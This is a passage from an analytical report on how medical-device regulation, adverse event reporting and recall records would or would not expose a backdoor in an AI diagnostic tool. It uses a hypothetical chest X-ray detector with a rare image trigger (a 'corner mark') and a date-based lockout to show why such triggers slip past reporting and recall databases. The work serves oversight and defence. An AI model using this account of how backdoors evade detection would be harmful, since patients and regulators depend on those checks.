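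The AI Act applies alongside the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which already requires makers to consider information security when they develop software but doesn't mention poisoned training data. Under that regulation, a notified body, an independent organization designated by a national authority, assesses most diagnostic software before sale. AI software that needs this assessment is high-risk under the AI Act, and the notified body is supposed to check both sets of requirements together.

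The notified body also gets better access than the FDA normally asks for. Under the Act as adopted, it can examine the training data where relevant, and it can obtain the trained model and its parameters if other ways of checking have proved insufficient and it gives reasons. With both, an examiner could search the detector for a backdoor. The Act doesn't require this, and few notified bodies are likely to have much practice at it.

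Medical devices won't have to meet these requirements until August 2, 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to that date for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, and to December 2, 2027 for other systems. Systems sold before the applicable date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so Europe will have many older devices that nobody has assessed for poisoning. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices into a part of the Act where Article 15 would not apply to them directly. If lawmakers adopt that change, the protection would depend on what they write into device law.

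### Enforcement

In the United States, the FDA first checks a submission for completeness. Won and Shapiro (2023) explained in *It's the Law Now* that section 524B would join the agency's "refuse to accept" checklist on October 1, 2023. JD Supra notes that the FDA has since been able to turn away a submission for a cyber device that doesn't meet the requirements. Companies therefore have a strong reason to write a vulnerability plan and compile an SBOM, but the maker of the backdoored detector could do both and have its submission accepted.

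During review, the FDA can ask for more data and refuse clearance. In the FDA's example, alarm software for a nursing station lacks the encryption to resist a newly discovered threat. If the maker can't provide adequate data, the agency would probably find the software not substantially equivalent to the older product. After clearance, a company that fails to maintain secure processes or release the required patches commits a prohibited act under the device statute. All these powers depend on the FDA seeing a weakness in the documents or somebody reporting one.

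A settlement with Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, shows another way such a weakness can become known. In July 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the company would pay $9.8 million to settle allegations about machines it sold to federal agencies between 2016 and 2023. The government alleged that the machines' software had security vulnerabilities, that Illumina lacked an adequate program to find and fix them, and that it had falsely claimed to meet cybersecurity standards. No court ruled on the allegations, and they did not involve a backdoor.

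A former director at Illumina had raised the matter in a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf over false claims for federal money and keep part of what the government recovers. Her share was $1.9 million. The government maintained that the claims were false whether or not anyone had ever broken into a machine, so it didn't need to show that a patient had been injured.

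The same law could apply to a maker that sold the detector to veterans' hospitals and lied about a lockout date in its code. Several engineers might know about the date, and any of them would have a financial reason to come forward. But the attacker and an accomplice at the clinic may be the only people who know about the corner mark, in which case nobody at the company could report it.

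## The public record: what adverse event reports record

If nobody at the company knows about a hidden function, the first clue has to come from a hospital or a patient. The FDA collects such clues mainly through adverse event reports, which describe deaths, serious injuries or malfunctions that someone has linked to a device. According to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the agency receives more than two million of these reports a year.

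### Who must report, and when

Part 803 of the FDA's rules places different duties on makers, importers and "device user facilities", a group that includes hospitals and nursing homes but not doctors' offices. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives these deadlines, which run from the day the organization learns of the event:

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
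| Maker | Death, serious injury or malfunction | FDA | 30 days |
| Maker | Event that calls for action against an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has designated | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and maker | 30 days |
| Importer | Malfunction | Maker | 30 days |
| Hospital | Death | FDA and maker | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Serious injury | Maker, or the FDA if the maker is unknown | 10 working days |
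| Hospital | Malfunction | No duty to report | None |

A malfunction is reportable only if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. Doctors and patients can also report voluntarily through the FDA's MedWatch program.

Suppose the corner mark suppresses an alert, a radiologist finds the collapsed lung an hour later, and the patient recovers. The hospital doesn't have to tell anyone. If the radiologist complains to the maker, the maker must record the complaint and decide whether it describes a reportable event. An honest maker could decide that it doesn't, because the maker expects the detector to miss one collapsed lung in ten.

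*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty with a device that estimates a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, nobody can tell from that one case whether the device malfunctioned. If the device gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong, but no single report would show it.

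Device makers file more than 95% of the adverse event reports in the FDA's public database, according to RAPS, so their decisions largely determine what the agency sees. A company that had built a hidden function into a device would also decide whether complaints about it were reportable.

### What a report contains

The public database is called MAUDE. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists its fields, which include the product's brand and model number, the date and type of event, codes for the problem and its effect on the patient, the patient's age and sex, and whether the maker examined the device. A free-text section describes what happened. Many of the other fields suit physical products, such as the lot number, the expiration date and the date the maker got the device back.

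Adverse event reports have no field for the version of the AI model, the input it received, its output or the correct answer. A careful reporter could describe all four in the free text, but few would think to. For the detector, the version would show whether the misses began with the retrained model, and the scan would show the corner mark. An investigator could also run the scan through an older version and compare the result with the original output and the confirmed diagnosis.

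Outside researchers see even less than the FDA does, because the agency deletes the identities of the reporter and the hospital before publishing a report. They couldn't discover, for example, that several reports came from hospitals with the same type of X-ray machine.

The problem codes are also too broad to help much. The closest code for a missed collapsed lung may be the one for an incorrect or imprecise result. In a September 2026 tally from openFDA, the agency's public data service, that code appeared about 157,000 times, compared with about 12,000 for "Computer Software Problem". A researcher who searched only for software problems could easily overlook reports about the detector.

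The FDA is replacing MAUDE, although this has taken longer than planned. In March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single database for drugs, devices and other products, and scheduled MAUDE's replacement for May. But *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026), published in mid-July, still used MAUDE and described it as updated monthly.

The new system is supposed to publish reports in real time and make them easier to search. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) also tells companies to expect changes to the country codes and adverse event codes in electronic reports. The FDA's announcement doesn't mention new fields for AI models. Faster publication will help people compare reports sooner, but it won't add information that reporters didn't record.

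### From a missed alert to a report

A triggered error becomes useful evidence only if someone notices it, blames the device and reports it, and someone connects that report with similar ones.

At a typical hospital, the corner mark appears about once every 500 days. If 2% of scans show a collapsed lung, the mark hides a collapse about seven times a year across all 500 hospitals. That is once every 68 years at any one hospital, so hardly any radiologist would see it happen twice.

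Even the first step is uncertain. A radiologist who sees a collapsed lung on a scan has no particular reason to check whether the software had flagged it. An injured patient would attract more attention, but the detector usually causes harm by delaying care, and a patient who gets worse while waiting might have done so anyway.

Many people who notice a problem don't report it. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists several reasons why people underreport device problems in general: they don't recognize the device's role, don't know how to report, or work in a culture where reporting is unusual. Babic and colleagues add that doctors who find a triage product unhelpful may ignore it without telling the maker.

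Suppose that radiologists notice half of all missing alerts and complain about a tenth of those, and that the maker reports half of the complaints. With these invented proportions, 1 miss in 40 becomes a report. The corner mark would then produce about one report every five and a half years. Over the same period, the detector's ordinary misses, at 14,600 a year, would produce about 2,000 reports. The person who has to connect the reports would have only one relevant report, and its text would probably describe a missed collapse without mentioning the mark.

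An attacker who used the mark on many patients at one hospital would leave a cluster of misses, which would be easier to spot than misses in one or two patients.

Reports are much better at revealing a failure that affects every hospital at once. The line of code that stops all alerts after a certain date would silence the detector at all 500 hospitals on the same day. A typical hospital should get about five correct alerts a week, so a week without any would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Many hospitals would probably call the maker, which would then have 30 days to report the malfunction, or 5 working days if it had to act to address a substantial risk to public health.

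### Late and merged reports

Makers often miss these deadlines. MedTech Dive describes a study in the medical journal *BMJ* of about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Makers submitted 71% of them on time and 9.1% more than 180 days after learning of the event, while 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. More than half of the late reports came from three makers and 13 devices. According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, the researchers could not determine why makers reported late or what harm resulted. For a trigger as rare as the corner mark, a six-month delay matters less than the years-long wait for a second report.

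Summary reports, in which a maker describes several events at once, are a bigger problem. Since 2018, the FDA has let eligible makers submit them quarterly for malfunctions. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people*, describes a November 2026 *BMJ* study of these reports. In the study, 57% of the reports gave the problem as an adverse event "without identified device or use problem", and 38% used the code for insufficient information. In 11%, the maker wrongly stated that the report covered only one event, which left nearly 12,000 events uncounted.

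*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) classed 552 of 903 such devices (61%) as eligible for summary malfunction reporting. If the detector were one of them, its maker could combine three months of missed collapses in a single report. Grouping them might help the maker notice a pattern, but anyone reading the report would not see the details of the individual scans.

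### What studies of AI devices have found

In an early study published in 2023, a team at Macquarie University in Australia read 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021 on 25 devices that use machine learning and sorted the events by cause. Problems with getting data into the device, such as a scan that stopped halfway, contributed to 82% of the events. Only 11% began inside the device, mostly with an algorithm error. About 16% of the reports described actual harm. One mammography product accounted for 69% of the reports, so these proportions may not apply to AI devices in general.

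Some of the harm occurred when the device was working as designed. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes home heart monitors that showed a normal rhythm while their users were having heart attacks, which the monitors could not and were not meant to detect. Some users delayed seeking care because of the result. People connected these events to the device because a heart attack soon proves a reassuring result wrong. A delayed diagnosis of a collapsed lung does not point as clearly to a software error.

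Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. They write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their breakdown by product type contradicts the 98% figure. The four types with the most reports have 776 of the 943, or 82%, and four devices can't have more reports than the four largest types. Even so, two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 63% of the reports. Babic and colleagues warn that this doesn't make them bad products, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

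Most AI devices have no adverse event reports. Lin and colleagues found reports for only 36 of 691 devices (5%). Those 489 reports covered 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Ren and colleagues found matching MAUDE reports for 52 of 903 devices (6%). Another 25 devices appeared only in safety notices that makers had published in Europe, so MAUDE did not include some problems that were already public.

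A device may have no reports because it is reliable, because it has few users, or because its users don't notice or report its errors. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) found relatively more reports in clinical chemistry, cardiology and neurology than in radiology, which has by far the most AI devices. This is possibly because some users can check a device's answer more easily. Someone who doubts a glucose reading can take another within minutes, while a radiologist may have to wait for further tests.

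The largest of these counts comes from the Reuters investigation published by Tuoi Tre News in February 2026. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 on devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. That share is a poor estimate of how often the AI itself was wrong, because the 115 may include ordinary software crashes and some of the other reports may describe an AI error only as a wrong result.

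| Study | AI devices | Reports cover | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macquarie University | 25 | 2015 to October 2021 | 266 reports |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | Devices cleared by July 2023 | 489 reports on 36 devices |
| Babic and colleagues | 823 | 2010 to 2023 | 943 reports |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | Up to August 2024 | 52 devices with reports |
| Tuoi Tre News (Reuters) | 1,357 | 2021 to October 2025 | At least 1,401 reports |

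The totals aren't directly comparable, because the teams used different device lists and matched reports to them in different ways. None of the studies can give a failure rate, since MAUDE doesn't record how often hospitals use a device. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, concludes that such reports show AI can be involved in harm but don't reliably show how often.

Someone looking for a hidden pattern would also have to read the reports individually, because the labels are unreliable. Two reports in Babic and colleagues' data are labeled "death", but their free text gives no sign that the device was involved. Two others are labeled "malfunction", but they concern a patient-monitoring platform that failed to send emergency alerts to the intended recipients, which could be fatal if it happened again. The event date is missing from 32% of the AI reports, compared with 22% of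 reports on devices in general. Without dates, an investigator can't check whether failures began on a particular day or after a particular update.

### TruDi: many reports and no clear cause

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. It had been on the market for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. According to Tuoi Tre News, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and has since received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

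At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to these reports. Most cases allegedly involved wrong information about where the surgeon's instruments were inside the patient's head. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain, reportedly leaked from another patient's nose. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued in Texas. One suit alleges that the product was "arguably safer" before the AI was added, and another alleges that the company aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology.

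Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when the events happened. Integra says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the injuries and the system or its AI.

Reports rose from 8 in about three years to at least 100 in about four, which is roughly a ninefold increase per year. But the number of reports depends on more than safety:

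reports = operations × problems per operation × share of problems that people report

If surgeons performed three times as many operations and people became three times as likely to report a problem, the number of reports would rise ninefold even if the system were no more dangerous. Reuters did not give the number of operations. The FDA may also receive several reports about one incident, and it warns against using its reports to measure how rates change over time.

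It is also unclear which part of the system was at fault, if any. Acclarent said the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points. Most of the injury reports concern the location of the instruments, which could depend on other parts of the system. The same surgeon, a paid consultant for Acclarent, performed both operations in the lawsuits, which makes it harder to separate the system's effect from anything else the cases had in common.

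The increase is still a good reason to investigate. An investigator would need the number of operations before and after the change, the software version used in each case, and each patient's scan with the recorded instrument positions. Running the same data through both versions would show whether the new software produces different output. Nothing in the Reuters account suggests a planted function or a hidden trigger, but finding one would require the same evidence.

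### Sonio Detect and Medtronic: disputed errors

In some reports, the submitter blames an algorithm directly. In June 2025, the FDA received a report about Sonio Detect, which uses machine learning to help analyze fetal ultrasound images. The submitter called the algorithm "faulty" and alleged that the software linked fetal structures with the wrong body parts, but did not mention any harm to a patient. Samsung Medison, which owns the product, told Reuters that the report "does not indicate any safety issue" and that the FDA had not asked for any action.

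The passage that Reuters quotes leaves out which structures the software mislabeled, and whether it did so on every image or only on images from a certain machine. If the fault had a trigger, the last detail would be the most useful.

The dispute over Medtronic's implanted heart monitors concerns what counts as an error. At least 16 reports claimed that the AI-assisted monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses, though none mentioned an injury. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one abnormal event. The company attributed some of the others to "user confusion" or data display problems, but declined to explain each case fully.

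So the same 16 reports could represent 16 missed events or one. Medtronic may well be right, and it was better placed to check than anyone reading the public database. But outsiders can't easily verify its conclusion without the heart recordings and the algorithm's output for each one. The company also states in its product literature that the AI can misclassify real abnormal rhythms, so even a confirmed miss could be a known limitation.

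In another case, investigating a single patient's result did lead to a specific cause. Babic and colleagues describe a patient whose heart scan analysis by the company HeartFlow was negative in January 2019. The patient later had serious chest pain, and a new scan showed that the earlier result had been wrong. This prompted an investigation, and HeartFlow traced the error to one of its analysts rather than to the software.

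### Proposals for AI-specific reporting

Babic and colleagues propose that makers of AI devices send the FDA quarterly updates as well as reports of individual events. The updates would include performance checks and describe significant changes to the training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use the device. They acknowledge that it is unclear what counts as a substantial change, and suggest that makers report too much when in doubt. But makers can't report changes they don't know about, such as a new type of patient at one hospital.

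One of the proposed checks is for stability, which means that similar patients should get similar answers. In mathematical terms, there should be a reasonably small number K such that, for any two inputs:

difference between the outputs ≤ K × difference between the inputs

Two copies of the same scan, one with the corner mark and one without, differ by only a few pixels but might get very different scores, such as 0.95 and 0.05. The maker could look for such jumps by comparing scans that a patient had on successive days, or by searching for small changes that reverse the answer. This is the proposal most likely to expose a trigger, because it doesn't depend on a complaint. However, image classifiers often have other weaknesses of this kind, so the maker might have to sort through many harmless or unrealistic examples to find the mark.

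Babic and colleagues also want independent investigations of deaths and serious injuries before makers file their reports. That could prevent the kind of dispute seen with TruDi, but it could also delay reports that are often late already. The investigation could instead begin after the initial report. Either way, it would cover only events that already look serious.

*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* draws on drug safety monitoring. Researchers don't fully understand how some widely used drugs work, but they can still study their side effects in large populations after approval. The comparison is useful for AI models that nobody can fully explain, but software changes more often than drugs do. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorized radiology AI devices had received software version updates. Combining reports on different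 versions could hide a fault that exists in only one of them.

A more direct reform would add the four missing items to the report form. The model version would be easy to provide. The input would be harder, because a scan is a large file containing private medical information, and the FDA would have to keep it out of the public database. The correct answer may not be available until weeks later, if at all. A longer form might also discourage people from reporting, or they might leave the new fields empty. In all 943 reports that Babic and colleagues studied, the existing field for the event's location was either blank or marked "No information".

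The device could do some of this work. If the detector had a button for reporting a missed collapse, pressing it could automatically save the scan, the score and the model version and send them to the maker. The maker could then compare the saved scans and might eventually notice the corner mark. A radiologist would still have to notice that an alert was missing and press the button.

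## The public record: what recalls record

If enough radiologists pressed such a button, the maker might find the corner mark and would then have to correct the detector at 500 hospitals. The correction would probably be a recall, even though nothing goes back to the factory. The FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* lists repairs, adjusted settings and warnings to patients among the actions that can be recalls. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* (Kramer, Baker and colleagues, 2012) reports 523 recalls from 2002 to 2010 that companies attributed to software, 428 of which mentioned an upgrade.

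The legal definition of a recall, reproduced in the FDA's *Device Recall Overview*, covers only products already on the market that the FDA considers to be in violation of the law and would take legal action against, for example by seizure. It excludes routine servicing.

A backdoor could therefore disappear without a recall, for example if the maker corrected the clinic's false labels for an unrelated reason and retrained the detector. Companies must tell the FDA within 10 working days about a correction meant to reduce a health risk. A maker that found the backdoor and quietly removed it in a routine update would break this rule, but outsiders would see only a new version number.

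### Who finds the problem

A device can be recalled only after someone discovers a defect, and that is nearly always the maker. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, covers 3,934 recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Makers identified the problem in 3,788 of them (96%) and the FDA in 145. The FDA formally requested the remaining one. It ordered none of these recalls, and it has used its power to order one only four times since 1990, most recently in 1992.

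The FDA can find problems that a company has not reported. GAO describes a warming blanket for hypothermia patients that sometimes overheated and burned their skin. The maker had not reported the burns, although the law required it to, but an FDA investigator learned of them during a 2023 inspection. The agency sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the recall began that December. Burns are visible and have an obvious cause. An inspector looking for a hidden function in the detector would have much less evidence, since the company's files might contain only a few complaints about missed collapses.

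Once a recall has begun, the FDA assesses the hazard and assigns a class. The numbering runs in the opposite direction from the risk classes for devices:

| Recall class | Hazard | Recalls, fiscal 2020 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | 350 (9%) |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm | 3,468 (88%) |
| III | Harm unlikely | 116 (3%) |

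A recall of the detector would probably be Class II, because a radiologist still reads every scan. Class I would be more likely if investigators found that someone had used the mark to harm patients.

The FDA closes, or terminates, a recall when it decides the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts to fix or remove the product. Officials told GAO they often lack the staff to review manufacturers' progress reports or visit customers to check. The FDA might therefore not notice if a hospital never installed the corrected detector.

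### Three studies of AI device recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events, and delayed or lost functions for 44. At the time, 108 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

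Of the 182 events, 79 (43%) came within a year of the device's clearance, which Lee and colleagues describe as about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. They suggest that 510(k) review may overlook early failures. That is plausible, but the early share also looks larger because most AI devices are recent, and a device cleared two years before the count can't yet have had a recall in its fifth year. Early recalls also involve faults that people notice early, unlike the corner mark.

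The team then compared the odds of recall (the number of devices with a recall divided by the number without one). After adjustment for clearance year, specialty and type of company, the odds were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6). These companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events and 99% of the recalled units.

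Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch products too soon. Another possible reason is that these companies have more customers who could notice a fault. The analysis did not adjust for the number of units in use or for whether a device includes hardware. It relied on public summaries for validation and left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls. This last gap is serious for AI devices, because an update is the natural way to fix a model.

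In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) focused on the causes of recalls. They found 162 recalls in openFDA for 878 AI devices with 510(k) clearance, authorized from 1997 to March 2024. They compared these with 43,100 recalls of other 510(k) devices and a subset of 9,639 software-related recalls.

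| Recorded cause | AI devices | Software-related devices | All other 510(k) devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software design | 42% | 32% | 7% |
| Under investigation by firm | 23% | 6% | 9% |
| Device design | 8% | 15% | 14% |
| Process control | 7% | 5% | 11% |
| Process design | 7% | 2% | 2% |

Software design and device design together account for half of the 162 AI recalls. Another 11 (7%) had causes related to changes, such as in software or supplier, compared with 5% in each of the other groups. This is some evidence that updates cause trouble, but 11 recalls are too few to show that AI devices are more affected. Chen and colleagues also warn that the public databases lack detail on software faults and on how makers tested their products.

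In the third study, Ren and colleagues examined which devices makers recall sooner, using the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues. Makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%) by the end of August 2024, half of those within 458 days of FDA authorization. Ren and colleagues reported hazard ratios, which compare two groups' recall rates at any given time. Devices that combined software with hardware had 4.45 times the recall rate of standalone software, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) of 1.92 to 10.66.

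There is only weak evidence that devices with missing information about clinical studies had a higher risk of recall, although the article's summary emphasizes this finding. The hazard ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no difference or a slightly lower risk. Ren and colleagues used a lenient standard, counting a factor as raising the risk if the model put the probability of that at 80% or more. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, the model estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if there was a clinical study and 4.9% if there was none, and the intervals around these estimates overlap almost entirely.

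Reported problems with how people used a device had a hazard ratio of 3.33, again with an interval that just includes 1. The study recorded whether anyone had reported such a problem by August 2024, but not whether the report came before the recall, so some reports may be a result of the recall. Recalls may also have led to some of the European safety notices, since a company that corrects a product in the United States often has to announce the same correction in Europe.

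In this study, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in either the FDA's adverse event database or the European notices. Some reports may exist under a different product name, but this suggests that makers often learn of defects in other ways, such as through their own tests or complaints they didn't have to report. An honest maker could find a dormant fault in these ways, or even a backdoor planted by an outsider, without waiting for an injury.

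### Why the counts differ

| Study | Devices | What the study counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 878, only 510(k) | Recall entries and their causes | 162 recalls |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | Each pairing of a recall number with a device | 182 events, 60 devices |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | Devices with at least one recall | 43 devices |

One problem can have many recall numbers. Medtronic's *Urgent* (2023), a letter to customers, lists 16 recall numbers for a single security weakness in a family of insulin pumps. A researcher could count that as 16 recalls or as one, so recall counts are a poor measure of how many separate faults makers have found.

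The gap between 60 and 43 is harder to explain, because both figures count devices. Lee's team searched about three months later and had 47 more devices in its sample, but that is unlikely to account for all 17 extra recalled devices. Differences in matching probably explain much of the rest. AI devices have no product code of their own, so each team had to do its own matching of the FDA's list to the recall database.

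### Which code a backdoor would get

Each entry in the recall database has a field called "FDA Determined Cause". Health Law Advisor found it filled in for all but seven recalls. In practice, according to Chen and colleagues, the analysis of the cause comes mainly from the manufacturer's quality system, and the FDA checks whether the reasoning makes sense. A company that hid a function in its product would therefore have the first say in how the database describes the cause.

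The study lists 42 categories, from "Packaging" to "Use error". None is for sabotage, tampering or concealment. If investigators found a backdoor in the detector, the code would depend on how it got there, and several could fit:

- **The date condition in the program** would most likely go under "Software design", with the 68 AI recalls already there.
- **The poisoned batch of scans** entered through an update, so "Software design change" or "Software change control" would be reasonable. If the maker treated the scans as a faulty ingredient, it might choose "Nonconforming material or component".
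- **A backdoor inherited from a foundation model** could count as "Component design or selection" or, if the supplier had changed its model, "Vendor change control".
- **A function planted by an employee** has no good match. "Employee error" is the nearest by name, but the employee made no error.

Two other categories come closer to dishonesty. "Labeling false and misleading" could apply if the instructions left out a function that the maker knew about. "No marketing application" could apply if the function made the product a different device from the one the FDA had cleared. Both categories describe a legal violation without describing the device's behavior.

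Security specialists have a more suitable label, "Hidden Functionality", which is a standard entry in a public catalog of software weaknesses. *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, applies it to the backdoor in that patient monitor. The FDA could add a similar category to its list with little effort. This would help researchers find cases that someone had already recognized, but not uncover new ones.

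Many recalls have no informative cause code. In the data from Chen and colleagues, 39 of the 162 AI recalls (24%) are coded "Under investigation by firm" or "Other". Among other 510(k) devices, these two categories plus "Pending" and "Unknown" make up 26% of recalls. The FDA may change the recorded cause until it terminates the recall, which can take years.

A researcher could instead read the free-text reason for each recall, but this works only if the wording is specific enough. In their 2012 study, Kramer and colleagues searched the recall database for "security" and found a single recall, of a radiation therapy system. A search for "privacy" found none. Yet from 2009 to 2011 the Department of Veterans Affairs logged 142 malware infections affecting 207 medical devices at its hospitals, including one device that had arrived from the factory already infected.

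The comparison is not entirely fair, because these were ordinary computer viruses, and a hospital can clean an infected machine without a recall by the maker. But it shows that a fairly common security problem can be almost invisible in the FDA's records. Kramer and colleagues suspected that the recall categories did not adequately capture such malfunctions.

### What the absence of recalls can establish

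None of the three studies describes a recall for planted behavior in an AI device. How reassuring that is depends on the chance that someone would have found such behavior and described it recognizably. Call that chance d, and let r be the share of devices with a backdoor. By the rule of three, if 950 devices have produced no such recall, then with 95% confidence:

r ≤ 3 / (950 × d)

| Chance of discovery and a recognizable record (d) | Highest share of backdoored devices consistent with no recalls |
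|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 1% | 32% |

Nobody knows d, and it differs between backdoors. For a date condition that silences the detector everywhere, d would be close to zero before the date and high afterward. The absence of recalls is therefore good evidence that few AI devices have already failed in such an obvious way. For the corner mark, d could easily be 1% or less, and the bound then rules out almost nothing. This does not mean that a third of devices have backdoors. Attackers need a motive and access, which is a better reason than the recall record to think backdoors are rare.

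### Security recalls: pacemakers and insulin pumps

Two recalls of products without AI show how people find a weakness that ordinary use doesn't reveal.

In August 2017 Abbott offered new firmware for pacemakers from St. Jude Medical, which it had bought. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories' Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) credits the security company MedSec with finding the weaknesses. A skilled attacker nearby could bypass the pacemaker's check on who was sending it radio commands and then change its settings. The pacemaker also didn't limit how many radio wake-up commands it would accept, so an attacker could drain the battery by sending them repeatedly.

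The battery weakness resembles a dormant fault with a trigger. Each wake-up command is normal, but there is no clinical reason for a doctor's equipment to send an endless stream of them. Use had not exposed the problem, even though the American Hospital Association (2017) reported that 465,000 of the affected devices were in US patients. It also reported no known harm from the vulnerabilities.

The first public warning came from a short seller, an investor that profits when a company's share price falls. According to The Washington Times (2017), the short seller, Muddy Waters, published a report in August 2016 on alleged weaknesses in St. Jude products. St. Jude disputed the report and sued for defamation. The pacemaker update followed a year later.

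The insulin pump recall took longer. CISA's *Medtronic MiniMed 508 and Paradigm Series Insulin Pumps* names six outside researchers whose work led Medtronic to analyze the pumps further and report the weakness. The pumps did not properly check who was sending them radio commands, so a person nearby could change the dose or stop the insulin. Kramer and colleagues mentioned in 2012 that a man with type 1 diabetes had recently shown he could hack his own pump. He was probably Jay Radcliffe, one of the six researchers. Medtronic's recall began in June 2019.

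| | St. Jude pacemakers | Medtronic insulin pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Recall began | August 2017 | June 2019 |
| Who found the weakness | MedSec, a security company | Outside researchers, followed by Medtronic's own analysis |
| Time on sale before the recall | At least a year after the public allegations; the Accent and Anthem models had already left the US market | Probably more than seven years |
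| In use in the United States | 465,000 devices | About 4,000 patients |
| Known harm | None | None |
| Remedy | Software update at a clinic | Replacement of the pump |
| Recall class | II | II |
| Recorded cause | "Unknown/Undetermined by firm" | "Device Design" |

The last row comes from the entries for one model in each family. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Accent family of pacemakers* (2018) gives the reason as a "risk of unauthorized access", and the FDA entry for the Paradigm 511 pump refers to "potential cybersecurity vulnerabilities". Both recalls were about radio commands from unauthorized people, yet they have different codes, neither of which mentions security.

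A lack of reported harm does not prove that no one was harmed. In *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019), the FDA wrote that it was not aware of any reports of patient harm. But low blood sugar is a common complication of insulin treatment, so a doctor would have little reason to suspect an attack. Menon (2026), in *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, reviewed all 18 cybersecurity communications that the FDA issued from June 2013 to January 2025 and also found no reported injuries or deaths. The most likely explanation is still that few or no attacks took place, since the pacemaker and pump attacks required skill and physical proximity to the victim.

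Some users may not get a remedy even after a weakness is found. Abbott warned that the pacemaker update could cause a malfunction, including a complete loss of function, so doctors had to weigh that risk for each patient. The pumps could not be updated, and the American Hospital Association (2019) reported that Medtronic would provide alternatives. In an earlier recall of remote controllers for the same pumps, Medtronic at first notified only users whose pumps were under warranty, according to its *Urgent Medical Device Recall*. The detector would be easier to correct because its maker could send a clean model to all 500 hospitals without involving patients.

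In both cases outsiders found the weakness by studying how the products handled commands that no normal user would send. The same approach could expose a backdoor in the detector, but researchers would need a copy to test. Radcliffe could experiment on the pump he wore, whereas the detector runs on hospital systems, so a researcher would need permission from a hospital and possibly from the maker.

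## Observation in use: what monitoring by hospitals and makers can see

Hospitals and makers have a working copy of the device and a steady supply of real scans, both of which an outside researcher would have to request. The hypothetical detector misses about seven collapsed lungs a year because of the corner mark and roughly 14,600 others for ordinary reasons. Someone has to separate the two groups to find the backdoor.

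| Method | What someone compares | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Drift detection | This month's images and scores with those of an earlier month | Logs of inputs and scores |
| Comparison with diagnoses | The detector's answers with radiologists' final reports | Logs and correct answers |
| Repeated reference test | Tonight's answers on a fixed set of scans with earlier answers | A stored test set and a way to run it on the live system |
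| Sample review | The device's output with a clinician's own judgment | Clinicians' time |
| Second model | Two models' answers to the same scan | A second product and logs from both |

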